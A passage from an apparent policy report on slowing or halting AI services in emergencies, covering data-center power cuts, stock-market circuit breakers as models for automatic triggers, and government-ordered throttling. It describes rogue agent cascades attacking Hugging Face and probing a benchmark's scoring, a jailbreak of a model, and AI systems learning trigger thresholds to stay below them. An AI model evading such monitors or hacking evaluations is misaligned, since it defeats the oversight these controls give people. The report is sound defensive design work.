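| Work slowed | Training, fine-tuning, batch inference | Lower-priority training, fine-tuning and batch inference | Inference in Virginia |
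| Effect on protected work or users | Real-time inference unchanged | High-priority jobs kept nearly full speed | First token about 30 milliseconds later in Virginia |

The London trial ran for five days in December 2025. According to National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, the cluster responded to more than 200 simulated grid events. Some arrived without warning, including a replay of a power loss after a 2019 lightning strike. The software didn't know when jobs would start or finish, so this was a harder test than the one in Phoenix. But the cluster ran no live chat service.

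The test between Virginia and Chicago is the most relevant to throttling AI, because it restricted inference itself. Operators in Virginia limited the GPUs to 375 watts each and took some out of service. Token output there fell, and a load balancer sent the displaced requests to Chicago, where output rose by an equivalent amount. Since the operators also took GPUs out of service, the result doesn't show how much the power limit alone slowed the model. A benchmarking tool generated the requests, although Williams and colleagues describe them as live traffic in their introduction.

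All three trials were small, and employees of Emerald AI, which sells the software, led the research. The London cluster drew 130 kilowatts, and a 75-megawatt data center would draw almost 600 times as much. NVIDIA also lists a trial in Portland. *UK Trial Shows AI Data Centers Can Cut Power on Demand*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, mentions a planned 100-megawatt flexible site in Virginia, which would be a far better test of whether thousands of servers and their cooling can respond to a grid signal together.

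Sites could also reduce power use by changing where they send requests. *Creating Power Flexibility in Datacenters via Query Routing* (2026) models how the flow of requests determines GPU power and how much flexibility routing could provide. Query routing would give the grid operator more direct influence over inference, but its purpose is still to reduce power use at a particular place and time.

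### What Texas requires

Texas has some of the most specific rules. Its *S.B. No. 6*, which took effect in June 2025, combines a voluntary service with several duties. ERCOT, which operates most of the state's grid, runs the system, and the Public Utility Commission of Texas writes the detailed rules.

| Arrangement | Who it covers | Notice | What the site must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary service | Users of at least 75 MW that win a competitive tender | At least 24 hours | Stay curtailed until the emergency ends or power can safely return |
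| Backup or curtail | New or expanded sites above 75 MW with backup for at least half their demand | "Reasonable notice" | Run backup generators or cut load |
| Emergency load shedding | High-voltage customers connected after 2025, except critical ones | No fixed period in the act | Accept a cut |
| Sharing an existing power plant | New sites of at least 75 MW | 30 minutes to comply | Disconnect fully, without payment |

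ERCOT can order the second kind of cut only after using its available market services, except those that stabilize the grid's frequency. The 75-megawatt threshold applies unless the commission sets a lower one.

The last row comes from the Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205*, its rule for data centers that connect beside existing power plants. The commission first applied this part of the act to a 260-megawatt AI data center that developers plan to build with Google beside a wind farm. The law firm White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* explains that ERCOT should give the site an hour's notice "when practicable". The site must then disconnect within 30 minutes of an instruction, and may not join any paid demand-response program.

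The developer Crusoe objected that such fast shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission answered that the companies had accepted this risk in return for faster access to the grid. The same bargain could in principle also require data centers to disconnect in an AI emergency. Developers would probably resist this. Utility Dive reports that a gas producer and a trade group have already warned that the existing conditions could discourage similar projects.

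Texas is still changing its rules. In September 2026, its Public Utility Commission adopted standards for connecting large power users to the grid, after dropping a proposed non-refundable fee and extending some deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Those changes mainly affect who gets a connection and when, so they would do little to speed up an emergency power cut.

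### The dispute in PJM

PJM runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has many data centers. It wanted to let large new users connect without bringing matching power supplies if they agreed to power cuts as a grid emergency approached. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission rejected that plan on October 9, 2026.

FERC found that PJM's plan intruded on the states' authority over retail electricity and appeared to discriminate against large users, according to Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. One commissioner, David Rosner, nevertheless said that data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes him as saying that states need to set that order and that operators should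 first exhaust voluntary demand response.

PJM has an interruptible option for data centers that share a site with a power plant. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes a non-firm service that customers can reserve for short periods when the grid has room. PJM cuts these customers before those with firm service. In June, FERC accepted some of the terms for this and two related services, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Addresses Arguments on Rehearing and Requires Additional PJM Tariff Revisions* (2026). A month after the October rejection, PJM and other grid operators filed further proposals on large users. Some of these proposals concerned flexible demand, Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

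Federal emergency orders have also let PJM use backup power at data centers. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) summarizes a January order that let PJM direct data centers to run their backup generators as a last resort before or during the highest level of grid emergency. The department issued similar orders in May, June, July, September and October. The June order lasted three days and included batteries as well as generators, according to The Energy Mag's *DOE Lets PJM Tap AI Data Center Backup Power During Heat Wave* (2026). These orders reduce the power data centers draw from the grid by having them use their own generators or batteries, so the computing can continue.

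For Britain, the London trial is evidence of how fast a site can respond, but not of any legal duty to do so.

### Why a grid cut is a poor AI brake

The trials' speed would be adequate for many emergencies, but the legal procedures are slower. If the Google site received an hour's notice and then took its full 30 minutes to disconnect, a cascade that doubled every 10 minutes could grow 512-fold in that time. ERCOT can skip the notice when it isn't practicable, but the 30 minutes alone still allow eightfold growth.

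More basically, a site can lose its grid connection and keep computing. Under Texas' definition, backup generators must be able to supply at least half of a site's demand. The 100-megawatt site from the earlier example could therefore lose all grid power and still run its 30 megawatts of live inference on 50 megawatts of backup. The federal government estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*, though only part of it is at data centers.

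Some sites are also building power plants that never connect to the grid. The wider development around the Google site includes 933 megawatts of off-grid gas turbines. Google can use the wind farm without a contract for the gas, so the turbines wouldn't necessarily supply its building. If a neighboring data center did run on them, an ERCOT order to cut power wouldn't affect it.

When a site does reduce its computing, operators will probably slow training and batch work first because it can wait. They try to protect live services, and agents that need quick answers look like those services. This may be the right choice if the danger comes from a training run. But if agents are breaking into company networks, it would pause unrelated research and leave the agents running at full speed. It could also help the agents slightly if operators moved idle chips from training to inference after the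 power returned.

Moving work between regions creates a similar problem. The test between Virginia and Chicago succeeded as demand response because the requests moved to a place with spare power, but it would have failed as an AI brake because an agent could have carried on with hardly any delay. At 30 extra milliseconds per request, a session with 84 model calls, the average in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, would take about 2.5 seconds longer. PJM operates the grid at both sites, so it could have restricted them together, but it could not have done so if the requests had moved to Texas or London.

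Suddenly cutting power to many data centers might also damage the grid. If large data centers switch off together, generators briefly produce far more electricity than customers are using, and protective equipment may disconnect some generators. Webb (2026) reports in *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* that Texas adopted rules in July 2026 to keep data centers connected during disturbances and prevent cascading power outages. An operator responding to an AI emergency would want to reduce power in stages, which would take longer.

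Grid law is another obstacle, because the power cuts it allows are meant to keep the electricity system working. A general Texas rule, *Load Shedding, Curtailments, and Redispatch*, requires ERCOT to use non-discriminatory procedures for emergencies on the transmission system. It would be hard to justify cutting off one AI company under that rule while electricity was plentiful. FERC's objections to PJM's plan suggest that singling out data centers can be difficult even when the reason is a power shortage.

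The federal emergency power is broader but still poorly suited to shutting off data centers. In the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026), the secretary cites a sudden rise in demand, shortages of electricity and generating facilities, "and other causes". A government lawyer might argue that "other causes" include an AI emergency, but the law lets the secretary require the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity, which is nearly the opposite of refusing it to a customer. The argument would be much stronger if AI agents were attacking the grid, because cutting the data centers' power would then protect the electricity supply.

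### What would have to change

A grid operator cannot judge whether an AI model is dangerous, so a new law would have to name the authority that decides. The operator would check that an order was genuine and carry it out at the listed sites. The law would also have to protect the operator and utility from liability for obeying the order, or they might delay acting until their lawyers had reviewed it.

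The order would need to limit the electricity that the computing equipment uses from every source. Meters at the grid connection can't measure this, because a site running on generators draws almost no power from the grid. Inspectors would need readings from inside the building, or meters on the supply to each computing hall. Because the limit would apply only to computing equipment, cooling and fire protection could keep running while the servers shut down.

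Authorities could start with PJM's new registry to find the right data centers. It covers users of 50 megawatts or more and records their location, power supply and planned growth. For an AI emergency, it would also have to list the companies that run models at each site and a contact who can stop a particular job. The AI company would have to disclose where else it can run the same model, so that the authorities could send orders to several grids at once.

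A power cut would affect every user of the data center, so it makes most sense as a way to disconnect a site whose owner refuses to stop a dangerous model. Essential users would have to move elsewhere first.

New data centers could accept such a duty as a condition of their grid connection, much as the Google site accepted a 30-minute shutdown. That condition passes to later owners, which is useful in an industry where projects change hands before they open. Existing sites have no such condition, so lawmakers would have to impose the duty on them.

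## Automatic triggers and the record of stock market halts

Most of the brakes described so far require a person to decide that there is an emergency, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's staff had warning signs for weeks before they acted. A circuit breaker is a rule, set in advance, that automatically halts or slows activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. US stock exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, a year after the market fell by more than a fifth in one day. The exchanges record events to the second, and their experience is the best available evidence on when an automatic brake should engage.

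### Halts, price bands and speed bumps

US exchanges halt all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls too far below the previous day's close. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a review by the exchanges and advisers from large trading and investment firms, sets out the steps:

1. Before the market opens, a central data system calculates the index values that would amount to falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent.
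2. From 9:30 am, the system receives a new index value every second and compares it with those three levels.
3. If the index has fallen 7 percent, the system sends out an alert, and each share's main exchange orders a halt in that share.
4. After 15 minutes, the main exchange holds an auction to find a reopening price. Other exchanges in effect wait for it before they resume.
5. A fall of 13 percent causes another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day.

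The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3:25 pm.

Price bands do the same job for a single share. An official guide for investors, *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, explains that the band's limits are a set percentage above and below the share's average price over the last five minutes. If that average is $100 and the percentage is 5, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the price reaches either limit and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

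A speed bump delays every order, so it has no threshold. The US exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, which gives it time to update the prices of waiting orders before a very fast trader can exploit an outdated one. The delay matters only because traders race each other. An AI model writing 40 tokens per second takes about 70 times longer than this delay to produce one token, so the same delay would have no effect on an agent.

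### The five-second pause in May 2010

During the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of 30 large US companies dropped about 9 percent in 13 minutes and then rebounded. The market-wide circuit breaker did not halt trading because its lowest threshold at the time was a 10 percent fall, and that late in the day only a 20 percent fall would have triggered it.

A much smaller brake did stop trading for five seconds at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), in futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010) describes a chain of stop orders, standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to set off the next order. In about a second, sellers took the price from just under 1,070 to 1,062. A stop order for 150 contracts then pushed it to 1,060.25, which set off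 more orders down to 1,059, and another order for 150 took it to 1,056. The next orders in the chain would have moved the price beyond a preset limit, so the exchange's software stopped matching trades.

Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose to 1,097 within three minutes. The official investigation, which Mother Jones (2010) quotes, found that selling pressure eased and buyers' interest grew during the five seconds. As CME's executive chairman, Duffy had an interest in crediting its software, but a presentation by the market regulators, SEC and CFTC (2010), also dates the rebound from the pause. The market had not fully recovered, though, as the futures industry body FIA reports that the number of orders waiting near the market price stayed much lower than before.

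A five-second pause appears to have stopped this cascade of automated actions, though one episode can't show whether the price would have recovered without it. An advisory committee to the regulators later praised the pause but thought five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Individual shares fared worse because only the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a rule for slowing trading in a share whose price moved too quickly. Duffy believes that orders went to other exchanges instead. NYSE slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10 pm, and 104 seconds later the company's shares sold for one cent. Procter & Gamble also reached its low after NYSE had slowed it. Duffy's third example, 3M, doesn't fit this explanation, since by his own figures it hit its low almost five minutes before NYSE acted. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports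 that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also blamed differing rules for making the disruption worse.

### More than a thousand halts in August 2015

After the flash crash, regulators introduced price bands. On August 24, 2015, extreme price swings triggered 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Trading paused in 302 of 1,569 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a share, according to Gerig and Murphy (2016) in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*. The S&P 500 fell by less than 6 percent, which did not trigger the market-wide breaker.

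Other safeguards contributed to the trouble. Rules meant to prevent a crash kept nearly half of the securities that the funds held from trading on NYSE at the open. Futures had already fallen 5 percent, their overnight limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Traders therefore lacked the prices they needed to value the funds, and the funds' own prices fell until they hit their bands too.

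Gerig and Murphy found that the funds with the largest jumps in trading volume were seven times as likely to pause as those with the smallest. In the sample they analysed, 180 of the 231 funds that paused first did so in the first 15 minutes, even though the bands were then twice their normal width. The bands were responding to a real disturbance, but each one accounted for only a single fund and not for the effects on others.

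AI accounts could interact in a similar way. If a provider throttles one company's agent, a second company's agent that depends on it may time out and retry, and the retries could trip the second company's limit. The provider should therefore count how many accounts have tripped their limits in the last few minutes. A sudden rise would justify a coordinated throttle and might reveal a problem that is not visible in total traffic.

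### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker in its present form first stopped trading at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when it did so four times in ten days. All the figures in the table come from the Working Group.

| Date in 2020 | Fall reaches 7 percent | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 am | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 am | 9.6% | 9.5% |
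| March 16 | 9:30:01 am | 12.2% | 12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 pm | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halts mostly worked. All of the more than 9,000 listed shares and funds halted promptly. Options exchanges also halted, but had to cancel about 5,000 trades that reached the reporting system too late. CME didn't receive the automatic alert. Its staff heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about a minute later, which is long enough for automated traders to do a lot. Traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts before the futures halts took effect.

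It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed the market, because they happened on days that were already exceptional. The index fell further after each one. The Working Group still concludes that they helped and did no harm, because prices were less volatile from second to second once trading had resumed. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, also found that selling pressure eased. Both organizations represent exchanges that run such halts. A separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after reopening, but so did trading volume, and investors bought more of the hardest-hit shares. The halts probably did bring buyers back after a few volatile minutes.

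Frequent rehearsals are one reason the process ran smoothly. The data systems run tests four times a year, and exchanges must take part in at least two. Preparations for a 2019 test revealed that exchanges had different plans for opening on the day after a full closure, and they then fixed the mismatch. In October 2020, CME began to reopen futures five minutes before shares to give traders a guide to prices. AI providers could restart in stages too, letting people's chat requests through first and unattended agents later, once staff have seen how the service behaves.

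### The magnet effect

An automatic halt can also cause the rush it is supposed to prevent. Traders who expect a halt soon may hurry to sell before it, which pushes the price to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

The best-known example is China, which introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016 and dropped it within days. A committee advising the SEC later cited evidence that selling in China intensified as the fall approached 7 percent, because people wanted to trade before the breaker closed the market. The committee suggested raising the first US threshold to 10 percent. The US breaker may have had a similar effect in October 1997, when the first halt lasted 30 minutes and the second, at a fall only about 3 percentage points deeper, closed the market for the day. Many people later thought that having the two thresholds so close together had added to the selling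 between the halts.

The Working Group found no magnet effect in March 2020, noting that the index continued past 7 percent on all four days and settled at different levels. This is weak evidence, because the theory concerns how people behave before a halt, and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back just before the halts, but the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that price falls seemed to accelerate toward the threshold. The question remains open, though traders clearly have more reason to rush when a halt lasts all day than when it lasts 15 minutes.

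AI customers could react in the same way. A developer who sees total use close to a public threshold has good reason to start tomorrow's batch jobs now, and those jobs could push use over the threshold. A short, mild throttle with a known end gives the developer much less reason to do so.

### Thresholds that became outdated

US exchanges needed several attempts to find suitable thresholds. The first, set in 1988, was a 250-point drop in the Dow Jones index, then equal to 12 percent. They raised it to 350 points in 1997, but the index had grown so much that this was a drop of only 4.5 percent when it triggered a halt that October. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998 and chose 10, 20 and 30 percent, which proved too high in the flash crash. The present levels, the lowest of which is 7 percent, date from 2012. The S&P 500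 fell 7 percent within a day only 16 times between 1962 and early 2021.

A threshold set in tokens would become outdated much faster. Traffic through OpenAI's developer service grew two and a half times in about five months, so a trigger set at twice the normal level in October 2025 would have been permanently on by the end of March. AI triggers should compare use with a recent baseline, such as the same hour in the previous few weeks.

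South Korea's experience shows that even a percentage threshold can suit a market poorly. Its exchange halts trading for 20 minutes if the main index, the KOSPI, stays at least 8 percent down for a minute, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *South Korea’s Kospi Halts Trading After 8% Plunge; SK Hynix Slides 12%* (2026) counts 13 such halts from 2000 to July 13, 2026, seven of them in 2026. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports another on July 29, which brought the year's total to at least eight, and one more followed in October. The breaker is meant to respond to the whole market, but it depends heavily on the share prices of two chip makers, which make up nearly 55 percent of the index according to The Indian Express' *AI-rally overstretched*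 (2026). An AI trigger based on total tokens would similarly depend on a provider's few largest customers.

Korea also has something close to a throttle, called a "sidecar," which suspends automated orders for five minutes while other trading continues. On July 7, the exchange suspended automated sell orders at 10:23 am but still had to halt the whole market at 1:51 pm, according to India Infoline's *Kospi Plunges Over 8%, Triggers Circuit Breaker* (2026). The sidecar may have delayed the halt.

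A provisional threshold makes sense when nobody knows the right one. US exchanges are taking this approach for overnight trading. Through the LULD Plan, their joint agreement on price bands, they proposed temporary bands based on those that some trading systems already use, and they will propose new ones after collecting data. The SEC (2026) has approved the first phase. An AI provider could go further and run a trigger for several months without connecting it to the throttle, to see how often it would have gone off.

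### Signals for an AI trigger

AI has no equivalent of the S&P 500, but providers already collect or could collect several useful measurements.

| Signal | Possible sign of a cascade | Innocent cause | How soon the provider knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent sessions | The number doubles several times in an hour | A product launch | Seconds, if the provider hosts the agents |
| Output tokens per minute | Use rises without more requests from people | A large batch job | Seconds |
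| Failed tool calls | Agents try many systems that refuse them | An outage at a popular website | Minutes |
| Abuse reports | Several victims describe the same behavior | A news story that prompts complaints | Hours or days |

Total token use is the easiest signal to measure, but a trigger based on it would miss a small, dangerous group of agents. By an earlier estimate, the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident could have produced about 1.2 million output tokens a minute. OpenAI's developer service was handling 15 billion tokens a minute in March, more than 12,000 times as many. Even if the group doubled every ten minutes, it would take about an hour and 45 minutes to raise that total by 10%. The provider should therefore also measure growth within smaller groups, such as sessions that share an account or contact the same outside systems.

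Failed tool calls are a promising trigger because agents that probe unfamiliar systems fail often. Most of the recorded actions against Hugging Face, for example, achieved nothing. The provider could count failures in the tool results it receives, although it would have to recognize them in ordinary text. Abuse reports arrive late, but they come from outside, so an agent that hides its activity from the provider can't easily suppress them.

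### How many alarms would be false

Suppose a provider checks the growth in agent sessions every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. Assume that growth exceeds the threshold in 0.1 percent of ordinary checks, that two real cascades happen each year, and that the trigger catches 90 percent of them. Then:

false alarms per year = 52,560 × 0.001 ≈ 53

real alarms per year = 2 × 0.9 = 1.8

share of alarms that are real = 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 53) ≈ 3 percent

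About 29 of every 30 alarms are false, even though the trigger gives a false alarm in only one of every thousand ordinary checks. The provider could require a second signal, such as a rise in failed tool calls. In this hypothetical example, the second signal appears in 80 percent of real cascades and 1 percent of ordinary checks.

| Trigger | False alarms per year | Real cascades caught, out of 2 | Share of alarms that are real |
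|---|---|---|---|
| Growth alone | 53 | 1.8 | 3% |
| Both signals, if false readings are unrelated | 0.5 | 1.4 | 73% |
| Both signals, if failed calls also rise in a fifth of false growth alarms | 10.5 | 1.4 | 12% |

The last row is more realistic than the one above it, because a product launch can cause both a surge in sessions and a wave of errors. All these numbers are assumptions, and nobody appears to have published real ones. The assumed numbers suggest that the second signal helps less than it first seems to, and it causes the provider to miss more cascades.

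Whether 53 false alarms a year are acceptable depends on what each one triggers. If each alarm halves the speed of agents for 15 minutes, customers get about 13 hours of slower service a year. By comparison, Claude's developer service was completely unavailable for almost 23 hours in 90 days in early 2026. An automatic shutdown 53 times a year would be much harder to justify. A sensible design would start a mild throttle based on growth alone, and would require both signals to start a deeper one and call in staff. Waking staff for every mild alarm would be a mistake, because they would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

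Triggers on individual accounts need even more care. If each of 100,000 accounts had one false alarm a year, the provider would throttle about 274 customers a day by mistake.

The false-alarm rate also affects how the throttle should end. An earlier section argued that a throttle should turn into a halt unless someone makes the case for restoring service. That is reasonable after people have identified a likely cascade, but not after an automatic alarm that is usually false. After the first alarm, the throttle could end automatically after 15 minutes if the signal has returned to normal. If it hasn't, or if the trigger goes off again that day, the throttle should stay on until somebody has investigated. Gruetzemacher's recommendation that systems restart in a restricted "safe mode" until responders have confirmed that the threat is gone would suit these longer throttles.

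The trigger can also fail. Gruetzemacher argues that if someone compromises a circuit breaker, the system should disconnect by default. For a service that hospitals use, a moderate throttle would be a better default when the measurements merely stop arriving. The provider could make such gaps in the data rarer by adding a second, independent meter, much as the Working Group asked for an independent calculation of the S&P 500.

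### Differences between markets and AI services

Markets have one agreed price for each share and a closed list of exchanges that must all obey a halt. Even so, US funds that hold Korean shares can keep trading while the Seoul market is closed, according to UA.News' *South Korea halts trading after KOSPI falls more than 8%* (2026). AI providers, by contrast, have no common measure of danger, and no list could include everyone who runs an open-weight model. A trigger at one provider would be more useful if it also alerted the others, as the US alert does for exchanges, but competing companies would first have to agree on what the trigger means.

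A pause also does more by itself in a market, because a falling price attracts buyers. The five-second pause in 2010 gave buyers time to place orders. Nothing similar counteracts agents that are breaking into networks, so a pause usually helps only if responders use the time.

The most serious difference is that an AI system might learn the threshold and stay below it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how a benchmark scored them, and similar agents could try to find out a trigger's rules. A threshold on growth would still slow them down. If the limit were 5 percent an hour, a cascade that stayed below it could double only about every 14 hours. But that could still mean more than 30-fold growth in three days, so the provider also needs a cap on total use and regular reviews that don't depend on an alarm.

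Exchanges publish their thresholds so that everyone can plan for a halt. An AI provider could publish what the throttle does, how long it lasts and how service resumes. It could disclose the exact thresholds only to auditors and change them at irregular intervals. Customers would then know what to prepare for, but neither they nor their agents could easily calculate how much activity they could run without triggering the throttle.

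## Throttling by government order

Stock exchanges operate their own circuit breakers under rules known in advance. A government can also order a company to slow a service, or slow it from outside against the company's wishes. Russia slowed Twitter from outside in 2021, and researchers measured the effects closely. The nearest AI case is a US order of June 2026 that restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models, and the company had to switch both off for everyone.

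### Russia's slowdown of Twitter

On March 10, 2021, Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet regulator, announced that it was slowing Twitter on all mobile connections and half of landline ones. It wanted Twitter to delete posts and claimed that about 3,168 tweets with illegal content were still online. Global Voices' *Russian internet regulator Roskomnadzor throttles Twitter loading speeds* (2021) traces the legal basis to a 2019 "sovereign internet" law and to amendments, passed a month before the slowdown, that allow throttling.

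Xue, Ramesh and colleagues (2021, *Throttling Twitter*) began measuring within hours, using eight connections inside Russia. They recorded a Twitter server sending a 383-kilobyte picture, then replayed the same data between Russia and their own server at the University of Michigan. On seven of the eight connections, the speed settled between 130 and 150 kilobits a second, at which the picture takes more than 20 seconds to arrive. The slowdown disappeared when they inverted every bit so that equipment along the way couldn't recognize the data, whereas congestion would have affected both versions.

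The throttle worked in four steps:

1. A phone or computer opens an encrypted connection by sending the name of the website, which is itself unencrypted.
2. An inspection box inside the internet provider's network reads the name.
3. If the name matches a Twitter address, the box monitors the connection in both directions.
4. The box drops any data above the speed limit, and the sender has to transmit it again.

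Roskomnadzor controlled the boxes directly, although they were inside the internet providers' networks, close to users. Previously, it had sent providers a list of sites to block, and each provider had used its own equipment. The new system let the regulator impose one limit across many providers at once. A member of the Russian parliament said this was the system's first use, according to The Record's *Academics* (2021).

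The first version slowed unrelated sites such as microsoft.com and reddit.com, because the boxes matched the characters "t.co", Twitter's link-shortening address, anywhere in a domain name. Roskomnadzor took more than a day to fix this. A similar rule for names ending in "twitter.com" lasted until early April. The regulator said it was slowing only pictures, audio and video, but Xue and colleagues found that the affected addresses included one that supplies code Twitter needs to function.

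Coverage was uneven. The untouched connection belonged to Rostelecom, the main state-owned provider. The throttling was intermittent on some other connections. One provider, OBIT, had to route traffic around the boxes in March to end an outage, and its customers had normal access to Twitter for about two days. A public test site still recorded large slowdowns on 401 Russian networks between March 11 and May 19.

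Many Russian government websites also went offline on the first day. Officials blamed a fault at Rostelecom, but commentators suspected the throttle, according to Global Voices (2021). Access Now, a digital rights group, reports that technology companies and Russian civil society groups also distrusted the official explanation. Nobody appears to have proved that the throttle caused the outages.

Twitter eventually removed 91 percent of the posts. On May 17, Roskomnadzor lifted the throttle on landlines but left it in place on mobile networks. Xue and colleagues count this as a success for throttling, but Twitter was also under pressure from fines of 8.9 million rubles and Roskomnadzor's threat to block the site completely after May 15. Later in May, Russia threatened to slow Google's services over videos on YouTube.

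### Deniable slowdowns and political pressure

Xue and colleagues describe the Twitter case as the first large-scale throttling of a particular service for censorship. Finkel (2021) disputes this in *Throttling*, a message to developers of the Tor anonymity network, saying that Iran used a very similar technique almost a decade earlier. Iran also slowed connections before its presidential election in June 2013, according to *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025). A government can deny throttling more easily than a block, because an ordinary bad connection also causes delays and lost data.

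Russia announced the Twitter slowdown but was less open about YouTube. When YouTube became much slower in Russia in July 2024, Rostelecom blamed Google for neglecting its equipment in the country. Alexander Khinshtein, a member of parliament, then wrote that the slowdown was a deliberate measure against Google and that YouTube speeds on computers could fall by up to 70 percent. Google denied causing the problem. In August 2025, Roskomnadzor announced restrictions on voice calls over WhatsApp and Telegram, citing fraud and terrorism, while text messages continued to work.

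Throttling can also be a step toward blocking. *New blocks emerge in Russia amid war in Ukraine* (2022), a report by the internet censorship measurement group OONI, found that Russian providers began slowing Twitter again on February 26, 2022, two days after the invasion of Ukraine, and were blocking it by March 4. At least some of the devices used for throttling in 2021 could already block sites, so a government's system for mild restrictions may need little change to impose severe ones.

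A secret AI throttle would be hard to recognize because customers are used to slow answers at busy times. Activists exposed Russia's slowdown of Twitter by comparing its download speeds with another site's. A similar test could send the same prompts to several AI models every few minutes and record how many tokens per second each one produces. It would probably reveal a sharp drop in one model's speed, but not a throttle that sends some customers to a smaller model. A government could also put pressure on an AI provider as Russia did on Twitter, by slowing its model until the company changes how the model answers political questions.

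Russia's method would slow chat users much less than agents that upload long histories. At 140 kilobits a second, a short answer of about a kilobyte takes less than a tenth of a second to arrive. But the boxes also limited uploads. At about 5 bytes per token, the 70,000 tokens of history and new text in a typical agent request at Ant Group come to 350 kilobytes, which would take 20 seconds to upload. Uploading 84 requests of that size would take 28 minutes. Developers could avoid most of this delay by compressing the history or storing it with the provider, and the limit wouldn't affect agents in the same data center as the model.

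### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying.

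The US government ordered Anthropic to block only some users, not to shut the models down for everyone, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it blocked all of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they now need a way to check users' nationality.

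Moon (2026), in *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported the suspension seven hours after the directive arrived, though Anthropic may have cut off access sooner. Seven hours is fast for a legal order, but it would be far too slow for a cascade that doubled every ten minutes.

Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, though the company didn't name a replacement in its statement. Fable 5 returned on July 1, 19 days after the order. Priority access could not have helped a hospital or utility whose software worked only with Fable 5, because there was no service left to prioritize.

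#### Anthropic's objections

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, and said it had received only verbal evidence. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known weaknesses. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

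Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be enough to justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts. This is one side of the dispute, from a company that was losing sales, and the government may have had evidence that the government didn't share. But the complaint about procedure is reasonable either way, because a company can't propose a narrower remedy if it doesn't know what the danger is.

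A throttle could not have satisfied this order, because a foreign national who receives one answer an hour still has access. A throttle might have satisfied a differently written order if the worry was that attackers would use Fable 5 to search large amounts of code for weaknesses. The government could have told Anthropic to cut every customer's output limit to a tenth for three days while both sides examined the evidence. That would have slowed a large search and left every customer some service, but it would have been the wrong choice if one answer could reveal a catastrophic weakness.

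### Powers to order a slowdown

Russian law explicitly allows the regulator to throttle a service. The US, the EU and China have powers that might let them slow down an AI model, but officials would have to interpret some of them broadly.

The June directive shows that the US government can use export controls to restrict an AI service within hours. These controls govern who receives a technology, but the Commerce Department can attach conditions to an export licence, so it could perhaps limit foreign customers to a set number of tokens per minute. That would do little about agents working for American customers, or about a company's own agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face. US electricity law and the pending Chip Security Act are also poor tools for throttling, as earlier sections explained.

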